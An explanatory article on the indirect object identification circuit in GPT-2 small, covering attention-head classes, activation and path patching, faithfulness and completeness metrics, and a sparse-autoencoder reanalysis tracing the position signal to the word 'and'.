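# The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small, re-examined with finer-grained nodes

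## What is the task, and what can count as a node in a circuit?

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence that contains two names, one of them repeated, with the name that appears only once. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 language models, nearly always gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one. This reliability has made the behaviour a standard example in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained neural network does through the causal interactions of its internal parts. Such an explanation is often a *circuit*, a small subset of the network's parts and the connections among them that accounts for the behaviour.

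*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) made of 26 attention heads, components that move information from one word to another. Other researchers have since studied the same behaviour using pieces smaller than heads. The question is what they learned by doing so, since a finer description can be longer without being more informative. Answering it requires knowing what the task is, how the model works and what exactly an experimenter changes when she "switches off" part of the model.

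### The prompts and the score

A language model reads text in units called tokens, and every name in this task is a single token. Four positions in the prompt have labels. IO is the indirect object, the name that occurs once (Mary). The subject, S, is the repeated name (John), with S1 for its first occurrence and S2 for its second. END is the last token ("to"), where the model predicts the next word.

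The two opening names can come in either order:

| | ABBA prompt | BABA prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Text | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to |
| IO | Mary, before "and" | Mary, after "and" |
| S1 | John, after "and" | John, before "and" |
| S2 | John, before "gave" | John, before "gave" |
| END | the final "to" | the final "to" |
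| Answer | Mary | Mary |

In the pattern names ABBA and BABA, the letters follow the order of the names in the sentence, with A for IO and B for S, and the last letter is the answer. Some papers omit the last letter and write ABB and BAB. A model that always picked the first name, or the name after "and", would fail on one of the two patterns. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates, used each in both orders, and filled them at random from a list of 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects.

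The model computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. The *logit difference* is the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the S name, and raising *e* to this difference gives the ratio of the two names' probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and put IO above S in 99.3% of cases. A logit difference of exactly 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. The mean probability of the IO name was only 49%, because a sentence like this can also continue with words such as "the" or "his", which the logit difference ignores. A component that raises both names' logits equally also has no effect on the logit difference.

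### How GPT-2 small moves information

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each has 12 attention heads, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. "Head 9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero, so the 144 heads run from 0.0 to 11.11. At every token position the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers, the *residual stream*. It starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position in the prompt. Each head and each MLP takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at END into logits with a normalisation step and a matrix multiplication. Because each head's output is added to the stream, an experimenter can remove or replace one head's contribution and then run the rest of the model.

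Leaving out normalisation and a scaling constant, the output of a head at position *t* is

$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{s\le t}A_{ts}\,W_{OV}\,x_s,\qquad A_{ts}=\operatorname{softmax}_s\left(x_t^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_s\right)$$

where $x_t$ is the stream at the position where the head writes and $x_s$ the stream at a position it reads from. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ compares a *query* from position *t* with a *key* from position *s*. The results become attention weights, which are positive and sum to one, and they settle where the head attends. The value-output matrix $W_{OV}$ settles what the head writes once it attends there. If a head at END puts a weight of 0.9 on Mary's position, it adds 0.9 times $W_{OV}\,x_{\text{Mary}}$ to the stream at END, plus small amounts from elsewhere.

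Only attention heads move information between positions. The names appear early in the prompt and the model makes its prediction at END, so any account of IOI must include attention heads. An earlier head can influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values.

### Removing a part, or swapping it

*Ablating* a part of the model means removing its contribution to see how the model's output changes. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts rely on a head's average output as a constant. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the part's output with its average over a set of reference prompts.

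The choice of that set matters because an average over IOI prompts would preserve whatever all IOI prompts share, including the fact that one name is repeated, which is needed to solve the task. So they averaged over prompts with three unrelated names ("When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to"), one template at a time to keep the grammar constant. Running a circuit by itself means ablating everything outside it in this way.

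*Activation patching* replaces an activation inside the model with its value from another prompt. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with landmarks. An experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the component's own. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

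For IOI, Wang and colleagues ran each prompt with the order of its opening names swapped and stored the outputs of heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. For the ABBA prompt in the table, the swapped version is the BABA prompt. They then ran the original prompt with the stored outputs in place of those four heads' own, and let every later layer recompute. Across their dataset, the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. At −0.99, John is about 2.7 times as probable as Mary. The two prompts contain the same names, repeat the same name and have the same answer, so the outputs of those four heads must depend on the order of the names.

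A patch of this kind captures the total effect of the heads by every route to the output. *Path patching*, which Wang and colleagues introduced, measures chosen routes alone. Suppose one wants to know whether head 7.3 acts directly on the query of head 9.9:

1. Run the original prompt, and a counterpart with three random names, and store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with head 7.3 set to its value from the counterpart. Hold every other head at its original value, and let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute.
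3. Record the query that head 9.9 would have computed in that run.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, replacing only that query with the recorded one, and let everything after it recompute.

No third head could react in step 2, so any change in the logit difference came along the direct route from 7.3 to 9.9, which in this method includes the MLPs between them. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

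### What to call a part

A circuit is a graph whose *nodes* are the units that an experimenter treats as single parts. Wang and colleagues treated each head at a given token position as a node. They noted that this is coarser than in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), where the nodes are *features*. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, formed by a linear combination of neurons. Olah and colleagues were studying an image classifier, InceptionV1, and proposed features as the fundamental unit of neural networks, a claim they labelled speculative.

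They argued in part that a network's ready-made units, such as neurons, can be misleading. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately. Olah and colleagues suspected that the network spreads each feature over many neurons to fit more features in, which they called superposition.

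Heads may not match jobs one-to-one either. One head may do several jobs: *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two. Ablating such a head removes all its jobs, and a label based on IOI prompts may describe only a fraction of what the head writes. Several heads may also share one job, in which case ablating any one of them changes little, and an experimenter who tests them one at a time could conclude that none matters.

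**Dictionary features** are one alternative. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Kissane and colleagues applied SAEs to the combined output of all 12 heads in a layer:

$$z=\sum_i f_i(z)\,d_i+b+\varepsilon(z)$$

*z* is the concatenated outputs of the heads, just before the layer's final matrix. Each $d_i$ is a unit vector, and $f_i(z)$ is its strength on the current token, which is never negative and usually zero. The constant *b* is the same for every input, and $\varepsilon(z)$ is the *error term*, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In their SAEs for GPT-2 small, between 3 and 21 features were active on a typical token, depending on the layer. A node is now one term of the sum, and ablating it means setting its $f_i$ to zero while leaving everything else, including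 the error term, unchanged.

Kissane and colleagues took the 12 heads together so that a feature several heads write jointly could occupy a single $d_i$. The dictionary doesn't capture everything a layer contributes, and the error term holds the remainder. Relative to zero ablation, the reconstructions recovered between 76% and 99% of the model's prediction performance, depending on the layer.

**Subspaces** need no dictionary. A subspace is a set of directions within an activation, in the simplest case one direction *v* of length one. Makelov and colleagues write the patch from prompt A into prompt B as

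$$\text{act}_B^{\text{patched}}=\text{act}_B+(p_A-p_B)\,v,$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the projections of the two activations on *v*. In a toy case with two dimensions, let $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$, $\text{act}_A=(3,\,1)$ and $\text{act}_B=(-1,\,2)$. The projections are 2.6 and 1.0, so the patch adds 1.6 times *v* and yields $(-0.04,\,3.28)$. Along *v* the activation now matches prompt A; at right angles to *v* it is still that of prompt B. An experimenter can search for a *v* whose patch changes the output in a desired way. Makelov and colleagues warn that success in such a search does not prove that the model itself uses *v*, because the patch may activate a pathway that lies dormant in ordinary running.

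**Edges**, the connections between nodes, can also be the unit of analysis. GPT-2 small has 28,512 head-to-head edges, counting three for each pair of heads in different layers because the earlier head can reach the later one through its query, key or value input. This count excludes the MLPs and doesn't distinguish token positions. Path patching every edge individually is slow, so automated methods often rely on *attribution patching*, which uses gradients to estimate, for many nodes or edges at once, what patching each one would do. One can also split an edge into the directions along which one head's output reaches another head's query or key.

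### When a finer account says more

None of these units is obviously the real one. SAEs show *feature splitting*, meaning that researchers find more or fewer features depending on their experimental choices, and they have no principled way to pick between the results. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this is a problem only if we assume a single true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without declaring one level to be the mechanism. Williams and colleagues think a decomposition should be judged by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

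We can test each reanalysis of the IOI circuit by comparing its predictions with those of the coarser account. The finer account *restates* the coarser one if it predicts nothing new, *refines* it if it answers a question the coarser account left open, and *corrects* it if the two conflict and experiments support the finer one. The relevant predictions are counterfactual, meaning they describe what the model would output if the prompt or some activation were different.

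Take an invented case. A coarse account holds that certain heads pass on where S1 stood, and leaves it there. A finer account adds that the heads count the place from the start of the prompt. Now there is a new prediction, that a few words of filler at the front will upset the model. If they do, the finer account has refined the coarse one. Had the coarse account claimed that filler makes no difference, the same result would have corrected it. And if the finer account had only listed the directions in which those heads write the place of S1, with no new prediction about any prompt or patch, it would have restated what was known. (The heads in GPT-2 small do not in fact behave like the ones in this example.)

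A claim based on finer nodes should be confirmed by an experiment that doesn't rely on those nodes. If ablating a dictionary feature lowers the logit difference, the direction matters, but the feature's label could still be wrong. An effect on the output is even weaker evidence when the subspace was found by searching for such an effect, since the search guaranteed it. Kissane and colleagues used dictionary features to form a new interpretation of the position information in the IOI circuit, then tested it by rewriting the prompts and patching whole attention-layer outputs, without using an SAE.

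Philosophers of causation discuss a similar standard called *proportionality*. Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, says a cause should be enough for its effect and also required for it. In his well-known example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. "Because it was red" is the better explanation, since any other red would have done. Likewise, a dictionary feature for "John, repeated" would be too specific a node if later heads reacted the same way to any repeated name. Woodward (2021), in *Proportionality*, distinguishes between asserting a dependence that does not exist (falsity) and leaving out one that does (omission). Correcting an account repairs falsity and refining it repairs omission, which Woodward treats as a matter of degree. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects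 that proportionality fails to pick out the right level and can favor explanations so general that they are nearly empty. Others worry that the lowest level would always be best, because it fixes the answer to every question. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, replies that an explanation gets credit only for the answers it actually displays. By that standard, the roughly 124 million weights of GPT-2 small do not yet explain IOI, although anyone with a computer can derive the model's every output from them.

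## What did the original circuit of attention heads claim?

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small completes these sentences by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), crossing out any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. In their circuit, different attention heads carry out these steps. Some heads act at S2 and detect that John has come up before. Other heads, at END, read that result from S2 and shift the attention of a last group of heads away from John. The last group attends to Mary and copies her name to the output.

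In this account, the circuit rules out John by shifting attention away from the name, not by deleting it. Much of what the heads pass to each other is information about where the name first appeared, rather than the name itself.

Wang and colleagues found the groups in reverse order, starting from the logits. They used path patching to find the heads that act directly on the logits, then the heads that act on those heads, and so on back to the opening names. At each stage they looked at where the new heads attend and tested what those heads do. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes, about 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position in a prompt. The preprint and its appendix table of every head both have 26 heads, but the abstract on the ICLR 2023 conference site has 28 in seven classes and no performance figures.

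### The heads that write the name

Wang and colleagues first path-patched each head's direct route to the logits at END, using activations from three-name prompts as replacements. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally favour the right answer. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so these heads normally count against the right answer.

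Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 put 0.59 of their attention on the IO name on average. They were called *name mover heads* because of the hypothesis that they copy whatever they attend to. One test over 500 prompts compared how much a head attends to a name with how much its output raises that name's logit, and the correlation was above 0.81. The logit contributions are approximate because they leave out the normalisation step before the logits.

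A correlation on IOI prompts could still reflect something peculiar to those prompts, so a further test set the heads' actual attention aside. It took the residual stream at a name's position just after the first MLP, $x_{\text{name}}$, and computed

$$W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\left(W_{OV}\,x_{\text{name}}\right)$$

where LN is the final normalisation and $W_U$ the matrix that turns the stream into logits. The result is the set of logits the model would produce if the head put all its attention on that name and nothing else contributed. The *copy score* is the share of cases, out of 1,000, in which the name itself ranks among the five highest logits. All three name movers scored above 95%. An average head scored below 20%.

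A name mover would therefore copy John as readily as Mary. Whatever favours Mary has to act on where these heads attend.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they write in the opposite direction, which lowers the logit of the name they attend to. With the sign of $W_{OV}$ reversed, their copy score is 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them *negative name mover heads* and speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident. Training penalises confident mistakes heavily, so slightly lowering the logit of every copied name may reduce the loss. *All's Fair in Love and Love* later described this behaviour as copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of a name that other heads are already copying.

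### The heads that choose between the names

To find what influences the name movers, Wang and colleagues set aside the heads' values, because the heads appear to simply copy. They also set aside the keys at Mary's position. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so what it computes there cannot depend on the second John, which comes later. That left the query, which each name mover computes at END.

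Path patching into those queries identified four heads: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching any one of them along this path significantly lowered the logit difference. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to S1 and less to the IO name. These heads are called *S-inhibition heads* because they normally reduce attention to S1. From END, they attend mainly to S2, with an average weight of 0.51.

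So these heads read from the second John and write information at END that keeps the name movers from attending to the first John, though these heads don't directly attend to the first John themselves. The information could be the name "John", which would make the name movers avoid any position that holds that name. Wang and colleagues call this the *token signal*. It could also be the position of the first John, which would make the name movers avoid that position whichever name is there. This is the *position signal*.

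Ordinary prompts can't tell the two apart, because John and John's place always go together. The experiment therefore extended the name-order swap described earlier, and patched in the four heads' outputs from several kinds of other prompt, the donors. Everything later could recompute, since the late heads that write names also react to one another. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the donors and the resulting average logit differences look like this:

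| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original (John) | Mary and John … John: 3.55 | John and Mary … John: −0.99 |
| Random name | Anna and Tom … Tom: 2.45 | Tom and Anna … Tom: −1.96 |
| Inverted (Mary) | John and Mary … Mary: 1.77 | Mary and John … Mary: −3.16 |

The top left cell is the baseline, since its donor carries the same signals as the original prompt. In the bottom right cell, both signals point to Mary, and the model predicts John over Mary almost as strongly as it had predicted Mary over John. The name movers in that run attend to S1 and copy it.

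Position matters more than the name. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54 in the top row, 4.41 in the middle row and 4.93 in the bottom row. Changing the name signal from John to Mary lowers it by 1.78 in the left column and 2.17 in the right.

Wang and colleagues summed this up in a formula:

$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

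$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the IO name. Cell by cell, the formula does as follows:

| $S_{\text{pos}}$ | $S_{\text{tok}}$ | Measured | Formula | Measured minus formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 0.45 |
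| −1 | 1 | −0.99 | −1.32 | 0.33 |
| −1 | 0 | −1.96 | −2.31 | 0.35 |
| −1 | −1 | −3.16 | −3.30 | 0.14 |

The average error is 0.28, or just under 8% of the baseline (the paper reports 7%). The formula ranks the six cells correctly but predicts too low a value in every one. It is closest when the name is random and the position original, and when both signals are inverted. Its coefficients match those from an ordinary least-squares fit, but it omits the constant. Adding 0.28 to every prediction cuts the average error to 0.10. A constant in Mary's favour would make sense if some of the model's preference for her reaches the output through routes outside these four heads, since the patch doesn't change those routes.

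The formula's prediction is worst in the cell where it gives 1.32 and the measured value is 1.77, an error of about a third of the predicted value. The donor for that cell has Mary as the repeated name, in the position John held in the original, so the two signals conflict. In that column, replacing John's name with a random one lowers the measured value by 1.10, and replacing the random name with Mary's lowers it by only another 0.68, whereas the formula predicts a drop of 0.99 for each step. The two signals are therefore only approximately additive. Wang and colleagues also report that, on average, the two signals account for the whole gap between the name movers' attention to IO and to S1.

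### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads read from S2, so something must have written the position of S1 there before layer 7. Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of earlier heads into the S-inhibition heads' queries, keys and values. Patching the values had the largest effect, while patching the queries had no significant effect. Four heads at S2 had notable effects through the values, and they fall into two pairs with different attention patterns.

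The *duplicate token heads*, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from S2 back to S1, that is, from the second John to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to the token just after S1, as *induction heads* do. That token is "went" in the ABBA prompt and "and" in the BABA prompt. Earlier work had already identified induction heads as a mechanism for continuing repeated text. If A was followed by B before, and A has just occurred again, they predict B.

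An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. At "went", a *previous token head* writes the information that the token before was John. When John comes up again at S2, the induction head's query for John matches that information, and the head attends to "went". Wang and colleagues looked for these earlier heads by patching heads' outputs into the induction heads' keys at the token after S1. They found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which both attend mainly to the previous token.

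To see whether the heads behave like this on other input, they ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again:

- Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did.
- Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token.
- Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after the earlier copy, and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting the next token.

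Three further heads, which the paper calls "fuzzy", act through the S-inhibition heads' keys but have less tidy attention patterns. Head 0.10 attends from S2 to S1 but also to the words between, and it did not stand out on the random tokens. Head 5.9 attends to the token after S1 and also to tokens before S. Head 5.8 gives the token after S1 a weight below 0.1, although only the start of the prompt gets more. The paper suggests that these three heads amplify the position signal. It counts 0.10 as a duplicate token head and the other two as induction heads, which brings those classes to three and four heads respectively.

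Both kinds of head at S2 attend to places that depend on where S1 is, so either could supply the position signal. When Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from prompts with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching from prompts with different names in the same places caused less than 8% of that fall. These heads therefore carry the position and hardly anything about the name. They don't need to carry the name to S2, because the token there is already "John" and the S-inhibition heads can read it directly.

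How the position of S1 reaches the S-inhibition heads is less clear. An induction head would usually raise the logit of "went" as the next word. In this circuit its output serves as a pointer to S1, but Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the S-inhibition heads use this pointer. For lack of time, they also did not check whether the duplicate token heads' $W_{OV}$ copies positional information. They had shown that the heads' outputs depend on the position of S1, but not how the outputs encode it.

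### Which kind of position?

"The place of S1" could mean several things. In the example prompts, swapping the opening names changes all of them together:

| | ABBA | BABA |
|---|---|---|
| S1's place counted from the start | 4th token | 2nd token |
| Distance from S1 to S2 | 6 tokens | 8 tokens |
| Order of the opening names | S second | S first |
| Side of "and" | after | before |

The signal experiment inverts the whole column at once, so it can't show which row the heads respond to. Wang and colleagues expected most of the position signal to concern the relative position of S1 and S2. Under this hypothesis, the S-inhibition heads would pass on something like "six tokens before the second John", and the name movers would avoid the token at that distance. Earlier work on induction heads had found similar arithmetic with positions.

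*Interpretability in the Wild* tested whether the S-inhibition heads pass on a token's position counted from the start of the prompt. It replaced their outputs with those from prompts that had a longer opening but the same distance between S1 and S2. If the heads passed on that position, it would now point to the wrong token and the logit difference should fall, but it was 3.56 before the patch and 3.57 after.

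That rules out a count from the start of the prompt, but it is weak support for the conjecture. A longer opening leaves the distance unchanged, and also the order of the names and the side of "and" on which S1 falls. All three readings predict the same null result. To separate them, one needs prompts that change the distance and keep the rest. The authors themselves wrote that they had no complete answer and counted the question among the most interesting ones left. (Kissane and colleagues later traced the signal to the word "and".)

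### The heads that step in

Every class in the circuit has more than one head, so Wang and colleagues worried that they had missed some. To check, they ablated all three name movers together. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although it should have collapsed if these heads do the copying.

Repeating the first search on the damaged model showed why. Other late heads now had large direct effects on the logits. The negative name movers had become less negative, and one of them, 10.7, now favoured the right answer. Wang and colleagues gave the name *backup name mover heads* to the eight heads that had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other class.

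The eight backup heads behave differently from one another in the undamaged model. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to IO and S1 and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to S1, and 9.7 attends to S2. The original paper describes the 2% threshold for selecting backups as arbitrary, and choosing different backups changes the circuit's behaviour little.

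It was unclear why the model compensates. The paper suggested dropout as a possible cause, since it switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. Copy suppression later turned out to explain part of the effect. Compensation is also a problem for path patching, which measures what a head contributes while everything else is running and can therefore miss a head that would take over if another failed.

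### How well the circuit held up

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. *F* is the average logit difference, *M* is the full model, and *C* is the circuit run with every other head ablated.

**Faithfulness** is measured by the gap |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| between the full model's logit difference and the circuit's, and a smaller gap means a more faithful circuit. The gap was 0.46 and the model's logit difference was 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of it. This percentage depends on the set-up. A re-implementation in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) measured a logit difference of 3.24 for the circuit and 4.11 for the model, or 79%, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* found the circuit much less faithful under a more precise method.

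**Completeness** asks whether anything is missing. Suppose a model had two separate mechanisms for the task, each sufficient alone. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful. The omission shows up when an experimenter removes that mechanism from both: the circuit has nothing left, while the model carries on. So for any set *K* of heads in the circuit, the *incompleteness score*

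$$\left|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\right|$$

should be small. There are far too many sets to try them all. Random sets gave small scores, and so did whole classes of heads. Wang and colleagues then built sets greedily. At each step they drew ten heads from the circuit at random, added to *K* the one whose removal changed the circuit's score most, and at the end kept the sets with the worst incompleteness.

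These sets gave scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness percentage is a coincidence). When such a set is removed from both, the circuit and the model differ almost as much as a model that does the task differs from one that doesn't. The model must therefore contain relevant parts or connections that the circuit lacks, but the sets reveal little about which ones. One set consists of two name movers (9.6 and 9.9), two induction heads (5.5 and 5.8) and a previous token head (2.2).

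The definition of completeness also has a weakness. Arcuschin and a co-author show in *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* that removing components from an incomplete circuit can make it complete. The sets *K* come only from within the circuit, so a smaller circuit is tested on fewer sets.

**Minimality** asks whether every head is needed. For each head *v* there should be some set *K* such that, once *K* is gone, removing *v* as well makes a clear difference. For most heads the rest of their own class serves as *K*. The same measurements show how much the circuit depends on each class:

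| Class | Heads | Circuit's logit difference without the class |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 2.11 |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 0.24 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 0.97 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | 1.31 |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | no figure for the class alone |

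The circuit depends most on the S-inhibition heads, for which it has no backups. Every head passed the test, but passing required a change of only 1% of the original logit difference. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely passed. Removing either one changed the score from 0.45 to 0.41, in a circuit that had already lost its name movers and negative heads. The table's entry for head 9.9 gives the intact circuit a score of 2.62, which doesn't match the 3.10 implied by a faithfulness gap of 0.46.

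For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit of 13 heads, half the full number, with no backup or negative heads and only two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. Its faithfulness score was 0.1, at least as good as the full circuit's. The omissions may cancel out, because removing the negative heads raises the logit difference, removing the backups lowers it, and the average over prompts reflects only the net effect. On the completeness test, the naive circuit did clearly worse than the full one with random sets and whole classes of heads, but both did about equally badly under the greedy search.

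Another test used new prompts that repeated both names. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by identifying the name that isn't repeated, it should make more errors when Mary is repeated as well as John. With a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" added in the middle of the prompt, the model preferred John, the wrong answer, in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%.

### What the MLPs leave unexplained

The circuit consists of 26 attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left all 12 of the model's MLPs running in every test of it. The 87% figure therefore reflects the heads and the MLPs together.

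They did measure the effect of ablating the MLPs. Ablating the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference, so the model prefers John. Ablating any other single MLP has little effect, but ablating the other eleven together brings the logit difference to −1.1. They leave what the MLPs compute to future work.

The circuit's "direct" connections between heads can therefore include changes made by MLPs. For example, the MLP of layer 7 or layer 8 could change what head 7.3 wrote before the query of head 9.9 reads it, and path patching would measure only the final effect. The first MLP comes right after heads 0.1 and 0.10, so it can alter what they write about the duplicate before any later head reads it. The copy scores of the name movers also start from the residual stream after that MLP, so they show that these heads copy the stream's representation of a name at that point, which may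 differ a good deal from the original token vector.

Variengien, who co-wrote the original paper, later tried a stricter test called causal scrubbing. It replaces activations on every path outside the hypothesis with activations from prompts that have other names, rather than with averages. With all MLPs allowed on the circuit's paths, the model kept 50% of its logit difference. A second version was more permissive about how the tokens reach the early heads, but allowed only direct connections between heads inside the circuit, and 22% remained. This suggests that the MLPs between the heads contribute substantially to the logit difference. In both versions, the standard deviation across prompts exceeded the mean, and he suspected that different names activate different structures in the model.

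Variengien gave two reasons why even the 50% falls so far below 87%. Substituting activations from other prompts does more damage than substituting averages. The original test also kept or removed whole heads, so a name mover could still receive the output of an induction head even though the circuit has no such connection. He concluded that the explanation was worse than the faithfulness score had led him to think, but that the results were not low enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims. His best guess was that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths also matter and nobody yet has a good way to describe them briefly.

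## What information about position do the heads pass on?

Wang and colleagues showed that heads at the second John (S2) supply the S-inhibition heads with the position of the first John (S1), but did not establish what form this information takes. Their best guess was the distance from S2 back to S1, though Variengien later called the evidence for it "quite small". Kissane and colleagues split the outputs of whole attention layers into dictionary features and concluded instead that the heads at S2 encode whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and".

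### Tracing a feature back to heads and words

Kissane and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each of GPT-2 small's 12 attention layers, using activations from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Training favours accurate reconstructions and penalises using many features at once. The vector *z* that each SAE reconstructs holds 768 numbers. Most of the dictionaries have 24,576 directions, 32 times as many, and those for layers 5 and 7 are twice that size. Because the training text was general, the SAEs learned any features that matter for IOI from ordinary writing.

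Each of the 12 heads supplies its own 64 numbers in *z*, so Kissane and colleagues could trace a feature to the heads it came from.

The simplest way to do so uses only the dictionary. Cut the feature's direction $d_i$ into 12 slices, one per head, and compare their lengths:

$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

The result is head *k*'s share of feature *i*. If a direction has length 0.8 in one head's slice, 0.6 in another's and zero elsewhere, their shares are 57% and 43%. An even spread would give every head about 8%. A feature's shares are the same for every prompt.

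*Direct feature attribution* works on one token of one prompt. The SAE computes a feature's strength by multiplying *z* by a vector $w_i$, adding a constant and setting negative results to zero. Before that last step the strength is a plain sum over heads, and each head's output is in turn a sum over the positions it attends to. Leaving out the constants,

$$f_i^{\text{pre}}(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{12}w_{i,k}^{\top}z_k=\sum_{k=1}^{12}\sum_{s\le t}A^{k}_{ts}\,w_{i,k}^{\top}v^{k}_{s}$$

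where $A^k_{ts}$ is head *k*'s attention weight from position *t* to position *s*, and $v^k_s$ is the value vector it reads there. Each term is the contribution of one earlier word through one head. For a feature active on the second John in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the sum gives the amount that came from "and" and the amount that came from the first John. It takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why a head attended to "and" in the first place.

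Both measures agree with what was already known about the circuit. Kissane and colleagues found many features in layer 3 that are active on repeated tokens and draw mostly on the earlier copy. Head 3.0, one of the original duplicate token heads, contributes prominently to these features. Induction features draw instead on the token after the earlier copy.

The head shares also revealed a difference between two induction heads in layer 5. The top features of head 5.1 are active when at least two tokens in a row have occurred before, while head 5.5 needs only one. Kissane and colleagues checked this without an SAE, using random tokens. Head 5.1 put less than 0.3 of its attention on the expected position after a one-token match and more than 0.7 after longer matches, whereas head 5.5 already reached 0.7 after a one-token match. This difference probably explains why the original circuit includes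 5.5 and leaves out 5.1. In all 15 of the original templates, the token before S2 differs from the token before S1, so John is always a one-token match.

### Three features in layer 5

Kissane and colleagues began with layer 5, which contains three of the circuit's four induction heads (5.5, 5.8 and 5.9). On IOI prompts, they set the features at S2 to zero one at a time, let the later layers recompute, and recorded each change in the logit difference. Each dictionary feature is at zero on most tokens, so zero is an ordinary value for a feature, though it would be an unusual output for a whole head.

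Hundreds of features were active at S2 on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 (about 6% of the model's usual 3.56) when ablated. Ablating the error term had a minor effect by comparison, so the dictionary missed little of what matters in this layer.

The features matter on different prompts:

| Feature | Prompts where it matters | Proposed meaning | Example |
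|---|---|---|---|
| L5.F7515 and L5.F27535 | BABA | A repeated token whose earlier copy came before "and" | **John** and Mary … **John** |
| L5.F44256 | ABBA | A repeated token whose earlier copy came after "and" | Mary and **John** … **John** |

Path patching identified the same three features when each was removed only from the S-inhibition heads' value inputs at S2. The features therefore affect the answer through the same route that the original circuit analysis identified for the position signal.

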